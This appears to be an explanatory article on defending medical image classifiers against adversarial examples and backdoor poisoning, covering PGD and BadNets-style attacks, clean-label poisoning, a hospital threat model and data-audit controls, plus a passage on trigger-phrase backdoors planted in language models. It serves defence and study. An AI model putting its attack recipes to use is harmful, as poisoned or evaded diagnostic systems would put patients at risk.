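# Protecting Medical Image Classifiers from Adversarial and Backdoor Attacks

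## How diagnostic image classifiers work and how they are attacked

A medical image classifier is a program that takes an X-ray, scan, skin photograph or tissue slide and returns a diagnosis, usually as a probability for each condition on a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights using thousands of examples labelled by doctors. No programmer writes the diagnostic rule, and nobody can simply read it from the trained weights.

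Diagnostic image classifiers face two main kinds of attack. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an image before it reaches a trained classifier so that the classifier gives a wrong answer. The altered image is called an adversarial example. In a backdoor attack, the attacker interferes with how the model is made, so that it behaves normally until an image contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model then returns the diagnosis the attacker chose, called the target class. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning, which means adding or changing training images or labels.

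### From the scanner to the radiologist's screen

The chest X-ray classifier VinDr-CXR is a useful example because Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs*, described how they built it and connected it to a provincial hospital in Vietnam. An X-ray machine saves each picture as a DICOM file, the standard format for medical images. The file holds the pixels and tags such as the patient's ID, machine type and body part. It goes to the hospital's PACS (picture archiving and communication system), which stores images and sends them to the screens where radiologists read them.

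The training images came from partner hospitals, and none came from the hospital that later used the system. At least one radiologist labelled each image by hand. The team trained the classifier on 38,065 frontal chest X-rays, counting images marked "No finding" as normal and all others as abnormal, and checked it on 9,611 more. Many developers shorten training by adapting a pretrained model, which someone else has already trained on other data, to the diagnostic task. Very large, general pretrained models are called foundation models.

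Once the system was running, a small web service pulled every new image from the PACS and used the DICOM tags to keep only the chest X-rays. One network checked that the view was frontal. The classifier then gave the probability that the X-ray was abnormal, and if this exceeded 0.5, another network drew boxes around the suspected lesions.

Hospitals differ in how such a result reaches the radiologist. *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* describes a cloud server that sends marked-up images back to the PACS for the radiologist to check and passes its findings into the written report. *Bringing AI to the clinic* adds priority scores, which change the order in which radiologists read examinations. The Royal College of Radiologists' 2026 consultation draft, *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, calls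 for the analysis to be ready before a human reader starts and keeps the radiologist responsible for the report. A fooled classifier therefore does not lead directly to a wrong diagnosis, but it can still sway the radiologist or delay the reading of an urgent scan.

Attackers and defenders both have openings along most of this route.

| Stop on the route | What an attacker could do | What a defender could do |
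|---|---|---|
| Scanner and its workstation | Alter pixels as the machine saves them, or place a trigger object in the picture | Lock down the device; sign files at the source |
| Network and PACS | Swap or alter a file in storage or in transit | Restrict access; encrypt traffic; verify signatures |
| Collection and labelling of training images | Contribute images with a trigger; change labels | Vet contributors; scan the images for poisoning |
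| Pretrained model | Publish a model that already has a backdoor | Check its origin; search it for backdoors |
| Training run | Tamper with the code or the weights | Control code and machines; train for resistance to altered images |
| Testing before release | Nothing further: a backdoor passes ordinary tests | Attack the model on purpose |
| AI server | Send queries to study the model; replace the model file | Screen incoming images; limit queries; verify the file |
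| Result on its way back | Change the result and leave the model alone | Authenticate messages; watch for odd patterns of results |

Evasion attacks happen while the model is in use. The attacker needs a way to change each image and usually some knowledge of the model, but does not need access to its training. The changes can be too faint for a person to notice. The attack does not alter the model, so searching its weights for signs of tampering would find nothing.

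Most of the work in a backdoor attack happens before the trigger is used, perhaps years before, and every copy of the model carries the flaw. According to the attack taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both training and test data, because someone must later put the trigger into the image. This later step may need no computing if the trigger is a physical object such as a sticker. Besides data poisoning, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes attackers who edit the trained model's weights, in some cases by flipping a single bit in a computer's memory. Securing the PACS does not remove a backdoor that entered the model through earlier training data.

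### Altering an image

Training uses a number called the loss, written $L(\theta, x, y)$, where $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label and $\theta$ the model's weights. The loss is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. For each weight, software calculates how quickly the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. The list of these slopes is called the gradient. The software then uses the gradient to adjust all the weights slightly so that the loss falls, and repeats the process many thousands of times.

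An evasion attack turns the same calculation on the image. The weights stay fixed, and the attacker changes the pixels so that the loss rises:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the image, and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel. The limit $\varepsilon$ is called the perturbation budget. If brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a budget of 8/255 lets each pixel change by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the same formula for diagnostic models. An attacker who wants one particular wrong diagnosis lowers the loss for that target class instead. Some papers limit the total size of the change rather than the change per pixel, and the two kinds of budget are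 not comparable.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a way to approximate the maximum in one step, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows whether brightening each pixel would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. Taking the sign discards the steepness, so every pixel moves up or down by the full $\varepsilon$.

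One large step can miss, because the slopes change as the image changes. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and recalculates the slopes after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size $\alpha$ is smaller than $\varepsilon$, and $\Pi$ clips each pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. Attackers usually start from a random point within the budget and may restart several times. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several small test images. The runs ended at different altered images but at nearly the same loss. The researchers conjectured from this that gradient-based attacks will rarely do much better than PGD, which is a large part of why it is a standard test.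 The experiment could not rule out rare, much stronger examples that PGD fails to find. PGD also generates the altered images for adversarial training, a defence that trains a model on them.

Both methods need the model's gradients, so they are white-box attacks, made with full knowledge of the model. A black-box attacker has no access to the model's internals, but can train a surrogate model to imitate it and attack the surrogate with PGD. The altered image often fools the real model too. The attacker can also send the real model many slightly different images and use its outputs to guide the attack. According to NIST, recent methods of this kind typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An adaptive attack is designed to get past a specific defence that the attacker knows is in place.

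It also matters where the attacker alters the image. Hospital X-ray files usually have more pixels and shades of grey than a classifier accepts, so software reduces both first. An attacker who alters the file in the PACS needs a change that survives this step, while one who controls the AI server can alter the reduced image directly.

### Why tiny changes add up

A change too small to see can overturn a classifier's confident diagnosis. Goodfellow and colleagues explained why using a linear classifier, the simplest kind, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. If an image has $n$ pixels and the weights have an average absolute size of $m$, an attacker who changes every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$. The shift therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$.

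Take an image of 224×224 pixels, a common input size, which makes 50,176 pixels in all. Let the average absolute weight be 0.01, and suppose the X-ray of a sick patient gets a score of 2.0. The standard conversion from score $s$ to probability, $1/(1+e^{-s})$, gives a disease probability of 0.88. The attacker now changes each pixel by 2/255, or about 0.0078, darkening it where its weight is positive and brightening it where its weight is negative. The score falls by

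$$50{,}176 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{2}{255} \approx 3.9$$

to about −1.9, and the probability drops to 0.13. The classifier now calls the patient healthy, after a change of two brightness steps out of 255.

Random noise of the same strength barely changes the score, because its effects on individual pixels mostly cancel out. If every weight has a size of exactly 0.01, noise that moves each pixel by 2/255 in a random direction typically shifts the score by about 0.018, and the probability stays at 0.88. The attacker's change is 224 times as effective (the square root of the number of pixels) because every pixel shifts the score in the same direction. Robustness to ordinary scanner noise is therefore poor evidence of robustness to an attacker.

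The example slightly overstates the attacker's power, because black pixels at the edge of an X-ray cannot get any darker and part of the budget is wasted. Neural networks are also not linear, though Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the networks' usual building blocks behave in a nearly linear way, and they changed a large photo classifier's answer with a budget of only 0.007. Dong and colleagues also report a later explanation, that images contain faint patterns which help predict the label but which people do not use, and that attackers alter those patterns. The two explanations are compatible, and neither suggests that more training on ordinary images would solve the problem.

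### Planting a backdoor

The classic recipe dates from 2017, when Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, showed how to plant a backdoor by stamping and relabelling. The attacker copies a random share of the training images, stamps the trigger on each copy, gives the copies the target label and adds them to the training set. Training then proceeds on the mixture. If $T(x)$ is image $x$ with the trigger applied and $y_{\text{target}}$ is the target class, the training process minimises

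$$\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{\text{clean}} L(\theta, x_i, y_i) + \sum_{\text{poisoned}} L(\theta, T(x_j), y_{\text{target}})\Big]$$

where $N$ counts all the images in the set, and the poisoned share of $N$ is the poisoning rate. A large network can make both sums small at once. It fits the clean images by their real content. On the poisoned images the content varies and the stamp does not, so the stamp is by far the easiest cue for the target label.

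Gu and colleagues first tested backdoors on handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. Across all 90 pairings of true digit and target digit, the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the trigger failed at most 0.09% of the time. They then tested road signs, where models with a backdoor classified more than 90% of stop signs bearing a small sticker as speed limits. One of these models also classified a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note as a speed limit, with 95% confidence. Accuracy on clean signs was 90.0% without a backdoor and between 87.1% and 90.2% with one, depending on the sticker.

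The attacker ran the training, as a dishonest contractor might. In a further test, the victim downloaded the backdoored American road-sign model and retrained its final layers on clean Swedish signs. The retrained model's accuracy on ordinary Swedish signs was 74.9%, slightly better than a clean model's, but it fell to 61.6% when the sticker was present, so the backdoor had survived in a weaker form. Anyone who adapts a pretrained model to X-rays is in much the same position.

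Triggers have since become far more varied. Abbasi and colleagues list faint patterns blended across the whole image, natural-looking reflections, slight warping, and triggers that a second network generates for each image. Many defences look for one fixed patch and do poorly against the other types.

### Poisoning with correct labels

Stamping and relabelling images gives them wrong labels, which a careful reader who looks at the images will notice. Clean-label poisoning avoids this problem because every poisoned image keeps the label that a competent person would give it.

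The simple version, which stamps the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, hardly works. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, tried it on a standard set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. Even when they stamped a quarter of the target class, the attack succeeded more than half the time for only one of the ten classes. A picture of a bird labeled "bird" is easy to classify without the stamp, so the classifier learns to rely on the stamp very little.

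To fix this, they made the images harder to classify before adding the stamp. They altered each one with PGD, using a separate model of their own, so that its real content became a poor guide to the label, though a person would still see a bird. This made the stamp the easiest cue again. With 75 such images, 0.15% of the training set, the attack succeeded more than half the time for half of the classes.

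Making the stamp much fainter raised the number of images needed to about 300. An attacker could still use the full-strength stamp at the time of attack, and it worked almost always wherever the faint one had worked more than 20% of the time. The trigger in the training data can therefore be fainter than the one used in the clinic. Randomly cropping and flipping the training images, as many developers routinely do, defeated a stamp in one corner but made a stamp repeated in all four corners more effective.

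Clean-label poisoning can also work without a trigger. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) tried to make a network misclassify one chosen test image. They slightly altered an image from another class until the network's internal representation of it nearly matched that of the chosen image. A person would still label the altered image by its original content, but training on it with that label leads the network to put the chosen image in the same class. When the task was to tell dogs from fish, one poisoned image among 1,801 was enough in all 1,099 attempts, and overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points.

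That result came from conditions that favored the attacker, since the developers retrained only the last layer of a pretrained network and had more trainable weights than training images. When they retrained every layer, the attack required about 50 poisoned images and succeeded at most 60% of the time. The attacker also needs the exact target image in advance, so the attack is awkward to use against a patient who has not yet been scanned.

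### Why test accuracy misses a backdoor, and what to measure instead

Developers usually judge a model by its clean accuracy, the share of untouched test images that it classifies correctly. A backdoor acts only on images with the trigger, so it does not affect the score if the test set contains no such images.

Testing every possible trigger is impractical without a way to narrow the search. A black-and-white square of 3×3 pixels can have 512 patterns and sit in 49,284 positions on a 224×224 image, which gives about 25 million candidates for this crude type of trigger alone. Test results can also be misleading when developers set aside test images from the same poisoned collection they train on. Some of those test images carry both the trigger and the attacker's label, so the test marks the model correct when it responds to the trigger by giving that label.

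A small drop in accuracy would not raise suspicion either. VinDr-CXR's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms in one number, fell from 0.831 in the laboratory to 0.653 at the hospital with no attacker involved. Nguyen and colleagues suggested differences in patients and equipment as likely causes. A loss of half a point would not stand out against changes of that size. The attack becomes noticeable only if the attacker poisons too many images. When Turner and colleagues poisoned every image in the target class, the model relied entirely on the stamp and misclassified that whole class when the stamp was absent.

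Judging an attack or a defence therefore takes several other measures. The attack success rate is the share of attacked images that receive the answer the attacker wanted (some papers call it backdoor accuracy). Turner and colleagues leave out images that belong to the target class anyway:

$$\Pr\big[f(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \mid y \ne y_{\text{target}}\big]$$

where $f$ is the model. The formula in Abbasi and colleagues has no such exclusion, and the difference can be large. At the Vietnamese hospital, 72% of the X-rays were normal. The classifier caught 68.6% of abnormal images (its sensitivity) and cleared 83.9% of normal ones (its specificity). Suppose an attacker wants the answer "normal" and uses a trigger that has no effect whatever. Counting all images, the attack success rate would come out at about 69%. Counting only abnormal ones it would be 31%, which is just the classifier's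 ordinary rate of missed cases. Any reported success rate needs the same figure for a clean model beside it.

Papers report poisoning rates as a share of either the target class or the whole training set. In the photograph experiments, 300 poisoned images made up 6% of the target class but 0.6% of the training set. Only the rate for the whole training set allows comparison between papers.

AUROC measures how well a test separates two groups, such as sick and healthy patients or tampered and untouched images. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen member of one group scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect separation.

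Robust accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on images altered by a stated attack within a stated budget. The number means little unless both the attack and the budget are given. Even then it is only an upper bound, because a stronger attack within the same budget can lower it.

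## Deciding which attacks to plan for

Anyone protecting a classifier must first decide which attacks matter. Security engineers record that decision in a threat model. For a diagnostic classifier, the threat model describes who might attack, what they would gain, which images, labels and machines they can reach, and what they know about the classifier. It also lists the attacks the defenders chose to leave out, so that nobody later assumes the defenses cover them.

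An attacker's role limits what they can change, and some attacks require more knowledge of the model than others. A technician who takes X-rays can put an object in the picture but usually cannot choose the label. An insurer has money at stake and receives finished images but has no access to the training set. Planting a backdoor takes much less knowledge of the model than PGD does. In *Explainability Matters*, Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021) assumed an attacker who can add chest X-rays to a training set but does not know how long training will last or how the developers will process the images.

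### Money as a motive

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) were early to argue that people would have reason to attack medical classifiers. They adapted the same type of pretrained network into three classifiers: one for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, one for a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and one for melanoma in close-up photographs of skin.

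They attacked each classifier with 20 steps of PGD and a budget of 0.02. They also made a visible patch, optimised over the whole training set so that it would work on any image and in any position. For the black-box versions, they prepared the attack on a surrogate of the same design that they had trained separately. The classifiers' accuracy was as follows:

| Images shown to the classifier | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
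|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Optimised patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Optimised patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch made from an ordinary image of the target class | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

The last row is a control, which shows that covering part of the picture did some damage, but far less than the optimised patch. The black-box attacker knew the network's design, which Finlayson and colleagues thought realistic because nearly all successful published medical classifiers came from a small set of pretrained networks. None of the three classifiers had any defence, so the results show how ordinarily trained classifiers fare but are little guide to a product built to resist attack.

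Finlayson and colleagues argued that medical billing creates a motive to attack classifiers. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on health care in 2016, and one estimate put medical fraud at up to $272 billion in 2011. Insurers often demand a particular test result before they pay, and Finlayson and colleagues expected them to start demanding a classifier's confirmation too. A skin clinic could then alter its photographs so that the classifier always recommended surgery. A court had recently sentenced a Florida dermatologist to 22 years in prison after he performed more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. An insurer could instead alter mildly positive retinal photographs so that it paid for fewer operations. Borderline cases suit both kinds of fraud, because specialists disagree about them and a reviewer would struggle to prove that the classifier's answer was wrong.

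People who can alter an image often have easier ways to cheat. A clinic could send an insurer a photograph of someone else's melanoma. Finlayson and colleagues anticipated this objection and argued that retinal photographs, X-rays and skin photographs can be nearly as distinctive as fingerprints. An insurer could therefore compare each new image with the patient's earlier ones, or search for the same body in images filed under other names. These checks would catch a swapped image but not a slightly altered one, which still shows the right patient.

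The reply works only where someone runs those checks. An insurer without them should add them before worrying about PGD, and the Florida dermatologist needed no algorithm. The billing argument also assumes that someone pays based on the classifier's output without looking closely at the image. Where a radiologist reads every scan, an attacker gains less by fooling only the classifier.

### How many poisoned images an attacker needs

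Attacks on training data have a different economy, because one successful attack can affect many patients. Abtahi and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, drew on 41 security studies to construct eight hypothetical attacks. Three involve medical images:

- Someone with access to the PACS slips poisoned X-rays into the retraining of a pneumonia classifier.
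- One hospital sends poisoned updates to a pathology model that many hospitals train together. They use federated learning, in which each hospital shares changes to the model's weights and keeps its images to itself.
- A supplier's pretrained imaging model arrives with a backdoor, which every hospital that adapts the model inherits.

The other five scenarios cover a language model that advises doctors, operating-room scheduling, fake patients who feed false histories into medical records, organ allocation, and the rationing of intensive care in a crisis. Most of the attackers are insiders, such as radiology technicians, data analysts and research coordinators, who can contribute data as part of their jobs but cannot access the model's code. Abtahi and colleagues rated their confidence in five scenarios as medium and in three as low. None received the top rating, which required direct support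 from health-care experiments.

Their most alarming claim is that 100 to 500 poisoned samples are enough, whatever the size of the dataset. For image classifiers they give a figure of 200 to 400, whether the training set has 10,000 images or a million. In the larger set, 250 images would be a poisoning rate of 0.025%, and collecting more clean data would give no protection. They explain that training usually passes over the data several times, so 250 poisoned images produce 750 to 1,250 exposures in three to five passes, regardless of the number of clean images.

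The studies they cite do not establish this for medical images. Their row for conventional image networks rests on *BadNets*, in which Gu and colleagues used handwritten digits and 8,612 road-sign images. In the digit experiments, Gu and colleagues singled out 10% as a low poisoning rate that was enough for the attack to work, but 10% means thousands of images. The row for vision transformers, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of small squares, cites a paper from February 2018, before researchers introduced the design in 2020.

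Abtahi and colleagues also cite *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020), which found that poisoning a fixed percentage of the data can succeed or fail depending on the size of the dataset. That is a good reason to report the number of poisoned images as well as the percentage, but it does not show that an attack needs the same number of poisoned images whatever the dataset's size. Other choices also had large effects in this benchmark. One attack with 800 poisoned images succeeded 69% of the time against the network its inventors had used, but as little as 18% of the time against a more common one.

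The finding that an attacker needs a near-constant number of poisoned samples, however large the training set, comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. They included in the training data 100, 250 or 500 documents that contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor.

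The result might carry over to images because clean examples almost never contain the trigger, so adding more of them does little to make the network unlearn the rule. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, found something similar in a model that learns to match photographs with captions. The effect of 300 poisoned photographs stayed about the same as the training set grew from 50,000 to 3 million. With 75 poisoned photographs, the effect stayed about the same until the training set reached about a million, then weakened. They measured how similar the model's internal representations of triggered images became, which doesn't directly show whether the model misclassifies them. In a direct test, 300 poisoned photographs among 3 million gave an attack success rate of about 50%. Model size also mattered, and a model with only a million weights never acquired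 the backdoor.

Other results on ordinary photographs are less favourable to the attacker. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) examined publicly available models with backdoors. At a poisoning rate of 1%, some had an attack success rate of only 40–70%, and attacks with lower poisoning rates generally failed. In a training set of 50,000 images, 1% is 500 images, the top of the range that Abtahi and colleagues give.

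Experiments on chest X-rays show that poisoning works. Nwadike and colleagues used a public collection of 112,120 X-rays and put a small black square on 40% of the training images. With a 3×3-pixel square, the model gave the target diagnosis a probability of at least 0.9 on 99.8% of triggered images that did not show that disease. A model without a backdoor did so on 27%. On clean images, the two models' best AUROCs were almost the same, at 0.851 and 0.846. But 40% means tens of thousands of altered X-rays, far more than one employee could slip in unnoticed. A much lower rate can also work. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports 98.9% attack success at 1% poisoning on a small chest X-ray dataset. Neither experiment tested whether a fixed number of poisoned images still works as the dataset grows.

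For diagnostic classifiers, the range of 100 to 500 poisoned images is a reasonable planning assumption but not an established result. A hospital should not rely on a large dataset to make an attack ineffective. It also should not assume that fewer than 100 poisoned images are harmless, because Turner and colleagues sometimes succeeded with 75 in a set of 50,000 photographs.

The pneumonia scenario in Abtahi and colleagues needs even more caution. In it, 250 to 300 poisoned images among a million make the classifier miss pneumonia in particular groups of patients. A patient group differs from a trigger such as a black square because the training set would already contain many correctly labelled pneumonia X-rays from that group, and training on them would counteract the poison. The argument that clean data cannot dilute the poison therefore fails here, and the number of poisoned images required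 would probably grow with the dataset.

### Hypothetical attacks and real ones

Neither Finlayson and colleagues nor Abtahi and colleagues describe a real attack on a clinical image classifier. The billing frauds that Finlayson and colleagues described in 2018 were hypothetical examples, and Abtahi and colleagues call their scenarios "threat modeling projections, not documented incidents".

Neither of these two works reports a real attack, but that is weak evidence that none has happened. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that a hospital would take 6 to 12 months to notice the pneumonia attack, because the missed cases would look like the effects of routine retraining or of known inequalities in care. That estimate is expert judgement too, since nobody has measured how long a real attack takes to detect. An attacker can also stay hidden by putting the trigger on only a few images. When Nwadike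 and colleagues put it on one test image in a thousand, the model's best AUROC was 0.85, no worse than on clean images. When they put it on one in ten, the best AUROC fell to 0.76.

When building a threat model, planners can rank threats by the access an attacker would need and the harm that would follow. Ranking them by how often they occur would require a count of past attacks, which is not available.

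### A threat model for a pneumonia classifier

Suppose a hospital uses a classifier to look for pneumonia on chest X-rays. A vendor adapted it from a public pretrained model and retrains it every year on X-rays from the hospital's PACS, using labels that software extracts from the radiologists' reports. A radiologist reads every X-ray, but those flagged for pneumonia go to the top of the reading list. The outcome to prevent is a "normal" result for a patient with pneumonia, whose X-ray would then wait at the bottom of the list and might get a less careful reading.

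Possible attackers include an employee with a grievance, a criminal who wants to extort money from the hospital, someone who wants to harm a particular patient, and a rival of the vendor who wants the product to fail. Their capabilities depend more on their permissions than on their job titles, because an outsider who takes over an analyst's account can do whatever the analyst can.

An attacker's control over pixels and control over labels need separate entries. A technician could tape a small metal marker where it will show on the X-ray, but the radiologist's report determines the label. If the technician marks only healthy patients, every label is correct. Turner and colleagues found that this simple form of clean-label poisoning hardly worked. A data analyst who assembles the retraining set is the more dangerous insider because they can change both the image and the label. To use the backdoor,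 however, the analyst needs either permission to edit images in the PACS or someone to put the trigger on a sick patient's X-ray.

The ranking below is a judgement for this imaginary hospital. It puts a threat higher if it needs less access or does more harm.

| Rank | Threat | Access needed | Harm if it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An analyst poisons the retraining set | Ordinary permission to handle images and labels, and a way to place the trigger later | Missed pneumonia whenever the trigger appears, until someone replaces the model |
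| 2 | The pretrained model already has a backdoor | Control of a model that the vendor chooses to use, and a way to place the trigger at the hospital | The same, at every hospital that uses the model |
| 3 | Someone swaps a patient's X-ray for a healthy person's | Permission to change files in the PACS | One patient per swap, but it misleads the radiologist as well |
| 4 | Someone replaces the model or changes its results | Administrator rights on the AI server | Every patient, until staff notice |
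| 5 | Someone places an optimised patch in the picture | Entry to the X-ray room, and the model or a good surrogate | One patient at a time, and the radiologist can see the patch |
| 6 | Someone alters an X-ray faintly with PGD | Permission to change files, and the model or a good surrogate | One late reading at a time, and the radiologist can still see the pneumonia |

The backdoored pretrained model could harm the most people, but it ranks second because the attacker must first get the vendor to choose that model and then reach patients at a distant hospital. The swapped X-ray and the faint alteration require the same permission in the PACS, but the swap ranks well above the alteration because it takes no knowledge of the model and also fools the human reader.

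The first threat also shows why the hospital should examine its own data before sending it to the vendor. Abtahi and colleagues give the example of 50 hospitals that each contribute 20,000 samples, with 250 poisoned samples all coming from one hospital. The poisoned samples make up only 0.025% of the whole pool but about 1.25% of that hospital's contribution, so they are much easier to find there.

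The order of these threats would change if the classifier were trained or used differently. If the vendor stopped retraining on the hospital's images, the first threat would shift to wherever the vendor got its data. If an insurer used the classifier to approve payments and nobody looked at the X-rays, swapped and faintly altered images would become the top threats. If the insurer then checked that each X-ray belonged to the right patient, swapping would become much harder, and faint alteration would be the more serious threat.

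## Controlling what people and hospitals contribute to training

The analyst at the top of that ranking handles images and labels as part of the job, so needs no stolen password to tamper with them. A developer who pools images from many hospitals should assume that some contributor could misuse similar access, and needs controls that work even if one does. The controls below come from ordinary data management. Poisoning experiments rarely include them, so the argument for them is based mostly on how the attacks work.

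### Five steps for pooled images

The developer begins by recording each image's hospital, scanner and date, the account that exported it, the source of its label and every later change. This record, called provenance, lets the developer refuse images of unknown origin and examine each hospital's share separately, though it does not stop an authorised person from submitting poisoned images under their own name. If someone later finds poisoned images, the developer can remove everything from the same account and retrain. The record should also cover pretrained models because, as Abbasi and colleagues note, an attacker who edits a model's weights may leave no trace in the training data.

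Stamping and relabelling requires control of both the image and its label, so nobody should be able to both add images and change labels. Bulk relabelling should need a second person's approval, and neither the requester nor the approver should be able to edit the log. These rules stop a lone analyst, but not two people working together or an outsider who has taken over both accounts. They also fail if the label comes from a source they don't cover. In the pneumonia example, software extracts labels from radiologists' reports, so anyone who can edit the reports or the software can change labels without touching the dataset.

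Once the images and labels have passed these checks, the developer uses cryptographic hashes to make later changes to the dataset detectable. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing a single pixel gives a different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. The developer hashes every image and label, then hashes the list of those hashes to get one number for the whole dataset. The training software recalculates this number before it starts and stops if the result differs from the stored one. This catches any change made between approval and training, provided the attacker cannot also replace the stored number. It does not catch poisoned data that was already in the dataset when the developer hashed it.

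Hashing also finds exact duplicates. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, found 49 pairs of identical files in a public collection of skin images, and 17 of them had one copy in the training set and one in the test set. Hashing would miss the stamped copies that Gu and colleagues used, because the stamp changes the hash.

The fourth step is to have a second doctor label a sample of images without seeing the existing labels. This is the main defence against false labels, but honest doctors also disagree. Abtahi and colleagues put the disagreement among radiologists at about 3–5% of cases, even on expert panels. At that rate, a contribution of 20,000 images would produce 600 to 1,000 honest disagreements, enough to hide 250 false labels. The direction of the disagreements helps to distinguish honest ones from an attack. Honest disagreements mostly concern borderline images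 and go both ways, while an attacker's false labels all name the target class and may include images that any radiologist would call clearly diseased.

Finally, the developer should hold new images for perhaps three months before retraining on them. In that time a hospital may discover that someone misused an account, or a patient's later scan may contradict a label. The developer can also train one model with the new batch and one without it, and compare them. This can reveal clumsy poisoning but, like any test on ordinary images, will probably miss a backdoor. Waiting also means the model takes longer to learn about a new scanner or disease.

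Clean-label poisoning, including the PGD version that worked for Turner and colleagues, can pass all five steps. The recorded origin is correct, the account has permission, the hash matches the file that arrived, the second doctor agrees with the label, and none of this changes during the three-month wait.

Taking the first hash earlier closes part of the gap. Altering images with PGD means editing the pixels by computer. If the scanner or the PACS hashes each image before an analyst can access it, the developer can later detect the edit regardless of the label. The hash would not catch an attacker who controls the scanner or the PACS, or a technician who places a real object in the picture. Such an object acts like a plain stamp on a correctly labelled image. Plain stamps on correctly labelled images hardly worked on small photographs but might work better on X-rays. For these cases the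 developer has to rely on statistical scans of the training set.

### How many images to audit

In the earlier example of 50 hospitals, one hospital's 20,000 images include 250 poisoned ones. If the poisoned share is $p$, an auditor who draws $n$ images at random misses all the poisoned ones with a probability of about $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of drawing at least one, the auditor needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

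In the pool of a million images, $p$ is 0.025%, so the audit needs about 12,000 images. In the one hospital's share, $p$ is 1.25%, so about 240 are enough. If the attacker used only 75 poisoned images, auditing that hospital's share would require about 800.

The auditor rarely knows which hospital to suspect, and drawing 240 images from each of the 50 hospitals brings the total back to 12,000. Checking only 240 images is an option when there is a reason to single out one hospital, such as a recent change of staff. Otherwise, the benefit is that the hospitals can divide the work. At a minute per image, 12,000 images take 200 hours, but each hospital can check its own 240 in four. Someone other than the analyst who prepared the data should do the checking.

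An auditor may also draw a poisoned image without recognising it. If the auditor notices only one poisoned image in four, the two samples must grow to about 48,000 and 960. An audit by eye cannot find images with an invisible trigger and a correct label, however large the sample. False labels are easier to spot, but a sample of 240 would contain about three poisoned images on average and, at the rate given above, 7 to 12 honest disagreements. Auditors can improve their chances by comparing each image with the original in the PACS and by viewing many images side by side, so that a mark repeated in the same corner stands out.

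### What privacy law allows

Hashing, access logs and second readings work on images without patients' names. Other checks require linking records, for example to see whether the same lungs appear under several names or whether a later scan contradicts a label. Abtahi and colleagues argue that privacy law discourages such checks. In the United States, the HIPAA privacy rule lets hospitals use records for their own operations or for research under conditions that can include approval by an ethics board, removal of identifying details and a data-use agreement. Most hospitals still avoid large searches across identifiable records because they fear breaking the rules.

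The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives health data special protection and limits its use for new purposes. Abtahi and colleagues also read it as requiring explicit consent for automated pattern analysis that has legal or similarly significant effects. Dropping a suspicious X-ray from a training set would seldom have such an effect on the patient, but using the analysis to accuse an employee might well have one on the employee.

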